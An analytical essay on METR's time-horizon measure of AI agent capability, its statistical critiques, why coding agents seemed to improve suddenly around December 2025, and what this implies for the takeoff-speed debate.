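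Hours at least have a real zero, and employers pay for work by the hour, so an agent that can do jobs twice as long might be worth twice as much. But the length of a task also depends on who does it. METR gave contractors some repairs from its own software projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would be about 7 to 24 minutes based on the maintainers' times. Small differences in human skill and familiarity seem to multiply the time a task takes. If small increases in difficulty do too, a model that improves by equal steps will master tasks whose human times grow exponentially, and the steep curve will partly reflect how people slow down on hard tasks.

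### Are equal steps on the chart equally hard?

Even on a logarithmic axis, a tenfold increase in time horizon may take much more improvement at one point than at another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend and estimated its shape from the results.

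Their curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on all twelve measures they used.

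Oddly, this partly supports METR's published chart. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's original estimates almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may be a good record of how able models are at these tasks, with misleading minute labels on part of its axis. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason for the line to stay straight when METR adds longer tasks.

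Some of the acceleration around 2024 may also come from the move from single-step to multi-step tasks. METR's shortest tasks are single steps that take a person under 30 seconds, while the longer ones involve many steps. A small gain in accuracy on each step makes a much larger difference to the longer tasks, so steady improvement could look faster once models moved on to them.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, an agent's estimated horizon can fall when its performance improves. METR (2026) acknowledges that better performance on tasks where an agent succeeds 20% of the time can lower its estimated 80% horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

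### Few long tasks and many estimated times

METR's January set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. Timing people on tasks this long is difficult because it means paying several experts to spend days on each one, and some will fail. As a result, the time horizons of the newest models depend on the least reliable measurements.

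In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contained 19 software-engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With so few failures left, METR could hardly tell a very good model from an even better one. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March, she expected more than 100 hours. The horizon of one working week that METR reported in November is already well above her first forecast but still below her second.

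Cotra also doubted that the measure would make sense for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of finding one bug, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. But a month-long software project divides fairly naturally into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a project well enough is itself a long task.

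*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the estimated human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

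Errors in METR's human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If the times are all too long by the same factor k, every horizon is too long by k. On a logarithmic axis, this moves the whole line up by log k without changing its slope. The slope changes only if that factor varies with task length. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

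### Judgment and slow feedback

A program can mark the answers to all these tasks. Developers can use the same kind of automatic marking in reinforcement learning, so we expect models to improve fastest on them. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added some tasks of another kind.

In one task, a model had to design a new test of AI ability for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks call for judgment. A researcher may need months to find out whether a new test or research direction was a good idea, which makes it hard to give a model useful feedback in training.

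Models had still improved at such work. METR's staff rated the best designs, including those of Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Asking only whether METR would use a design misses this improvement, much as an all-or-nothing score hid the early progress in arithmetic.

Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that there are only a few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR therefore has no doubling time for judgment to compare with the 3.6 months. Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

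### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor and author Ramez Naam argues that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their employees gave to AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's. By this standard, the forecast in the original version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high.

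OpenAI itself reported on 18 November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The dispute is therefore about how large the gap is, not whether it exists. Naam answers three objections in his article.

One is that Epoch AI's index may not be the right way to make the comparison. Naam used it to estimate the horizons METR would have found for the companies' models, so his ratios depend on how well index scores convert into hours. For the reasons above, that conversion could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

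Another is that OpenAI and Google may be behind Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind. METR did examine Anthropic's internal records for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public part of the argument relies heavily on a version of Epoch AI's index, so "twice as fast" also depends on that index's units. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he sees a general acceleration when Anthropic's unreleased models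 are included.

The last objection is that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find an improvement that doesn't exist. Even a small share of such tasks would greatly lower an agent's 80% horizon. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. By METR's formula with β equal to 1, that would cut its 80% horizon by three quarters.

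Familiarity with the work could explain more of the gap. METR's times are for people new to a project, and its own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If OpenAI and Google counted the time their own experienced staff would need, that difference alone could explain much of the factor of 33 or 41.

Given these explanations, Naam's comparison is weak evidence that METR's measurements are wrong, but good evidence against using those measurements to predict what an agent will do in an office. His claim about the trend is harder to answer. A constant gap wouldn't change the doubling time, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the horizon for real work will take more than 3.6 months to double, though four months at one company is too short a record to establish a trend.

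### Which claims about speed survive

A change of scale can mean that every human time is wrong by the same factor, or that the scale stretches unevenly, as it does when we switch from hours to an index.

| Claim | Same factor throughout | Uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models can do longer tasks than their predecessors | Survives | Survives |
| The horizon doubles every few months | Survives | Fails |
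| Progress became faster after 2023 | Survives | May fail |
| Opus 4.6 added more than all earlier models together | Survives | Fails |

Stretching the scale unevenly keeps the models in the same order but changes the distances between them. Any comparison of the size of two improvements therefore depends partly on the scale, and so do most claims that progress was sudden. The scale doesn't affect the date a model first did a particular job, or how many months passed before another model could do it too.

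The chance that an agent will finish a given kind of task is a more direct measure of whether a change was gradual, because it doesn't need converting into hours or index points. By METR's formula with β equal to 1, an agent completes 20% of tasks that take a human four hours when its time horizon is one hour, 50% when it is four hours and 80% when it is 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, the rise from 20% to 80% takes 16 months, which is fast but still gradual.

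But it is an average over many tasks, and GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed at about two-thirds of the tasks near its limit. Someone who gives agents the same few jobs every week may find that a new model always completes a job the previous one never did, even if the average success rate for jobs of that length rose by only a few percentage points that month.

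## December 2025: why coding agents seemed to start working all at once

Programmers give agents similar jobs week after week, so they can easily notice when a job that used to fail starts to work. Around the end of 2025, many of them reported a sudden improvement. The best-known report came from Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran computer vision at Tesla. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that programming had changed "not gradually and over time" but in one particular month, and that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some exceptions he didn't name.

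METR's time horizons show nothing unusual in those weeks. There are four possible explanations for why agents still seemed to improve suddenly. The models may have improved sharply in a way that METR's tasks didn't measure. Steady progress may have made agents just reliable enough to be useful. People may have tried agents again after a break and found abilities that were already there. Or people may remember several months of progress as if it had happened all at once.

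### What Karpathy had said in October

When Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents "just don't work", he meant agents comparable to an employee or an intern, who remembers what people tell them and can operate a computer (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). In the same interview, he called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day, so his reversal was less complete than that quote alone suggests. Willison (2025) noticed Karpathy's demanding definition at the time, in a post with the same title as the interview. Only a day earlier, Willison had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents", using a less demanding definition.

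Karpathy was also cautious about using agents in his own programming. The Decoder reported that he preferred autocomplete for the time being and thought the industry was overstating what agents could do. So a change in what he was judging explains only part of the contrast between October and February.

Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In December he reversed the proportions. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming. He still advised watching agents closely on code that mattered, because they built on wrong assumptions without checking them and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

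### Programmers who give other dates

The programmer Armin Ronacher had changed his habits half a year earlier. In *A Year Of Vibes* (2025), published on 22 December, he writes that he became obsessed with Claude Code in April or May and was using it "almost entirely hands-off" by June. He says he had reached "a new stable status quo" and mentions no leap in the preceding weeks.

Wayne Joubert, who writes on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, describes a slower change. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* (2026), he estimated that agents helped with 20% of his coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% in April 2026. That is an average increase of five percentage points a month, but two estimates can't show whether the increase was steady, and Joubert remembers two spurts, one in the summer and one in December and January. He adds that both figures may be too low because he may not have been using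 the agents fully.

Others date the change to November. Willison's *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* collects several such accounts. The writer Paul Ford said that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" that month, and he began finishing side projects he hadn't touched for a decade. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, noticed the change only around January. People who agree with the collection's title are more likely to appear in it, so it can't be used to judge how common the experience was.

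### Did the models jump?

Several models came out between Karpathy's two statements. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. GPT-5.2 followed in December. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* links his change of mind to Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2.

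Test scores from those weeks show large gains on command-line tasks but hardly any on repairing code. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source programs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9%, compared with 77.2% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 58.1%, compared with 42.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who used agents for long jobs on the command line therefore had more reason to be impressed than someone who used them for single repairs.

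OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specifically for long jobs. When a session nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex shortens the history to the important parts and continues. Claude Code already did something similar, but OpenAI said this was the first model it had trained to work this way.

This was targeted training, which also produced much of the other progress in coding. In December 2025, Karpathy called reinforcement learning on checkable tasks a major new stage of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). The episode is therefore mainly evidence about how people notice an improvement, not about abilities that models gain without being trained for them.

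*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes an accidental comparison between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Over a weekend of early access, Opus 4.5 did most of the work on a large revision of one of Willison's programs, changing 39 files. When his access ended with some of the work unfinished, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and continued at the same pace. He thought Opus 4.5 was excellent, but couldn't say with confidence that he had seen a meaningful difference between the two models on his tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the problems left for Sonnet 4.5 may have been easier.

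METR's estimates are consistent with his view. Its January figures put Opus 4.5's time horizon at about one and a half times that of GPT-5, which had come out three and a half months earlier. The trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, predicts almost exactly that increase. The estimates show no sign of a jump above the trend, although both are uncertain enough that they could miss a moderate one.

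Some programmers did see a large difference. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, wrote that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude better" than models released months before. He had tried them on a series of increasingly ambitious projects, whereas many opinions of new models rest on a single result that may have been luck. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu had several 2026 models speed up the same piece of code many times. With one model on one setting, the speed of the finished code typically varied by 7.5% from run to run, while the averages of the best and worst OpenAI models and settings he tried differed by only about 7%. Anyone who tried each once could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training tasks for AI, told Luu that it is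 also easy to be amazed by a new model and then find that the old one was still running.

The models had improved more on long jobs than on short ones. The improvement was about the usual size for three or four months of progress.

### When delegating starts to pay

An ordinary improvement can still change what a programmer does. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer has to do the task by hand as well. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time in minutes is

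**45 + 60(1 − p)**

This is less than 60 only if the success rate p is greater than 0.75. Delegating takes 63 minutes on average at a success rate of 0.70, and 57 minutes at 0.80. An improvement of ten percentage points therefore moves a sensible programmer from never delegating to always delegating.

On a long task, a very small gain in step accuracy is enough to produce those ten points. If the task has 100 steps and every step must be right, raising step accuracy from 99.64% to 99.78% raises the success rate from 0.70 to 0.80.

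The programmer Fabian Giesen, whom Luu quotes, describes similar "phase changes" in ordinary programming. His way of working changes in steps even when the time needed to test an idea shrinks gradually. If the result appears in a fraction of a second, he just tries things. If it takes a few seconds, he first considers whether the test is worth running. If it takes minutes or hours, he plans each test and keeps notes.

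However, the threshold explains why programmers switched to coding agents better than it explains their excitement, since the programmer in the example saves only three minutes per task after switching. The saving becomes large when instructing the agent and checking its work take less time.

| Success rate | Expected time with 45 minutes of instructing and checking | Expected time with 15 minutes |
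|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 69 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 0.70 | 63 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 0.80 | 57 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 0.90 | 51 minutes | 21 minutes |

Delegation saves time when p is greater than the time spent instructing and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a task that takes an hour by hand, cutting instruction and checking from 45 minutes to 15 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25. Someone who has just begun to delegate sees the agent succeed, checks a little less, and so finds that more tasks are worth delegating. Karpathy described something like this at a San Francisco event, which Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he kept asking for more, couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent, and "just trusted the system more and more". But someone who checks less will also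 miss more mistakes, so some of the time saved may be lost later.

When delegating work takes less effort, some projects also become worthwhile for the first time. Ashworth used Claude Code to build a lighting-design program for an audience of three people. It took a few days, and he said he would never have found the time to write it himself.

### Why the total changes more smoothly

Programmers differ in how long they take to check an agent's work and how long they would take to do the job themselves, so they also differ in the success rate at which delegating becomes worthwhile. Suppose these thresholds are spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.95. If the agents' success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the share of programmers who delegate rises from 67% to 80%. The additional 13% can truthfully report that agents have just started working, even though the overall share has grown only modestly.

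This fits the scattered dates reported by Ronacher, Joubert, Karpathy and Ashworth. It also fits the smooth rise in the length of the longest Claude Code turns during the same months.

The same reasoning raises a problem for Karpathy's account. He presumably had tasks with different thresholds, so his share of delegated work should also have risen gradually. If his thresholds were spread over the same range, going from 20% to 80% delegation would require the success rate to rise from 0.35 to 0.80. Nothing in the test scores suggests a rise that large within a few weeks.

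Spending less time checking would remove the problem, because it would lower all his thresholds together. If he halved the time he spent instructing and checking, the thresholds would run from 0.10 to 0.475. He would then delegate two-thirds of his tasks at the old success rate of 0.35, and 80% if the rate rose to 0.40. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modestly better model and growing trust could together produce a change that neither would produce alone.

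### The Christmas break

In *November Inflection* (2026), the software author Martin Fowler points out that Christmas gave people who were normally too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. Karpathy was on a break as well. This helps explain why so many reports came at about the same time, since thousands of people testing agents in the same fortnight would all discover several months of improvement at once.

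Ashworth, for example, had tried AI coding occasionally for two years and found it useless. Then he tried it again and was astonished. He can't know from this when it became useful, because he wasn't using it between attempts.

To show that the ability was latent, someone would have to give the December tasks to the October models. Willison's return to Sonnet 4.5 is the closest thing to such a test, and it suggests that at least some of the ability was already there. In the same article, he asked companies to publish prompts that had failed on their previous model but worked on the new one, and regretted not keeping a better collection of failed tasks himself. With such a list, a programmer could find out in an afternoon whether new successes came from a better model or a more determined user.

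A break can't explain everything, though. Karpathy had been using agents daily in October, so he hadn't simply missed their progress. The extra time may have led him to give them larger tasks.

### What memory added

Some details changed as people retold the story. On 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November" felt like an inflection point, although GPT-5.2 came out in December. Fowler repeated the November date in May. Karpathy's account also became simpler. On 26 December, he wrote that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had become available over roughly the last year, and he blamed his failure to do so on his own lack of skill. In February, he described the change as taking a month and attributed it to better models.

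But people did not invent the episode in hindsight. Karpathy reported his change of habits in January, only weeks after it happened. GitHub activity records don't depend on memory, and those of Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, show scattered contributions from June to November and many more from December to February. These records cover one person and measure how much he worked on code, not how good his agents were, but they do show that something changed for him that winter.

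The evidence best fits steady improvement that took coding agents past a threshold of usefulness. The change seemed larger to each person as their trust in the agents grew, and the holiday led many people to discover it at about the same time. People later remembered the change as happening at a more definite date than it did.

### Two meanings of "sudden only in hindsight"

People who say that a change was sudden only in hindsight may mean that those involved experienced it as gradual and later remembered a jump. This fits Adam Tornhill, a programmer quoted by Fowler, who wrote his last lines of code by hand "sometime in late 2025" without realizing they were his last. It fits Willison partly. He saw no clear difference on the day Opus 4.5 came out, then described an inflection point six weeks later. But in between, he had used GPT-5.2 to convert a program from Python to JavaScript in four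 and a half hours. That went better than he expected, so he had new evidence as well as a changed memory.

The phrase can also describe a change that felt sudden but later turned out to follow a trend. This fits Karpathy, Ford and Woolf better, because they reported surprise soon after the event, while METR's figures show ordinary growth over the same period. In his January post, Willison describes both the gradual progress and the sudden change when he writes that models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

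### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Researchers had argued about a much larger version of this question for years. They wanted to know how abruptly the world would change as AI reached and then passed human ability, a period they call takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) expected a fairly gradual one. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would, in his view, already transform the world.

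"Slow" here still means much faster than today's growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Doubling now takes about 25 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposing view, that something may make the weaker versions far less useful. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he also objected to Christiano's framing, saying that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later.

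One argument for a rapid jump, summarised in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that humans became much more capable within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with earlier progress. A small change in the brain seems to have made an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, which left many easy improvements to find. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can.

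Coding agents support part of each view. Slightly worse versions did come first, and on some tests they were barely worse. But if the programmer in the example has to spend 45 minutes instructing and checking the agent, one that succeeds 70% of the time is worth nothing to them, while one that succeeds 80% of the time is worth using. Christiano's argument therefore describes the models' progress well, but not a single user's experience of it. It also describes a large population of users well if they need a wide range of success rates before an agent is worth using.

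The history of technology gives some idea of how common real jumps are. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that has since updated its count, examined 38 measures of technological progress. It called a jump large if a single event added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and robust if the event was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both. The researchers regard this as a loose upper limit because they had looked for cases likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

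The AI examples were smoother. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess programs never jumped by ten years' worth of progress. AI Impacts also found no jump that large when AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, beat its competitors, though it had only two earlier years of results for comparison. Yet Karpathy told Patel that AlexNet was a dramatic shift that "reoriented everyone" in the field. A jump of several years' progress would fall below the ten-year threshold and still be enough to make researchers drop their old methods.

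One of the large jumps closely resembles the coding case. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ships. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but their speed was of no use for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Once they could make the trip, more than a decade of improvement in speed took effect at once.

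### Forecasting the trend and missing the date

Grace adds that someone who knew the trend in rocket speeds and the speed needed to cross an ocean could have predicted a similar jump, the arrival of intercontinental missiles in 1957. Any rocket fast enough to travel that far was bound to be much faster than an aeroplane.

We know the trend in coding agents' time horizons better than the threshold at which delegating to them saves time. By METR's formula with β equal to 1, an agent with a three-hour time horizon succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks, which is the point where delegation begins to save time in the example. If instructing and checking take 48 minutes instead of 45, the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, which requires a four-hour horizon. With a doubling every 196 days, growing from three hours to four takes 81 days, so a forecaster who knew the trend perfectly but underestimated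 the time for instructing and checking by three minutes would predict the date 81 days too early.

Forecasts based on the trend are also uncertain. Cotra had used it in January to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by then, and she added a few more because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a range of about 15 to 40 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a result above that range.

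Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 12 hours by METR's estimate. Measured in doublings, the increase to 12 hours was already more than half of the growth Cotra had expected for the whole year. In March, she wrote that her forecast felt "much too conservative" and raised it to more than 100 hours. Besides METR's estimate, she took into account that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

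If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, it falls at the top of the range Cotra forecast in January. So far, that forecast has been closer than the one she made after the surprise, though METR has changed its tasks since then and the year isn't over.

Her forecasts for 2025 had gone wrong in a different way. She overestimated progress on most of the tests she considered but badly underestimated how much people would pay for AI. She had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion by December, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects that the starting figure she was given was too low, which would explain some of the error. But revenue depends on how many customers find AI worth paying for, and a trend in test scores doesn't show how many more would pay if AI were slightly better.

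People's expectations changed more than the measured trend did. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that many forecasters moved their dates for transformative AI closer in early 2025, then pushed them back further than before in the second half of the year. The excitement over coding agents followed soon after. By July, Wiblin (2026) thought the evidence for a general acceleration was impressive but less decisive than it first appeared, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.
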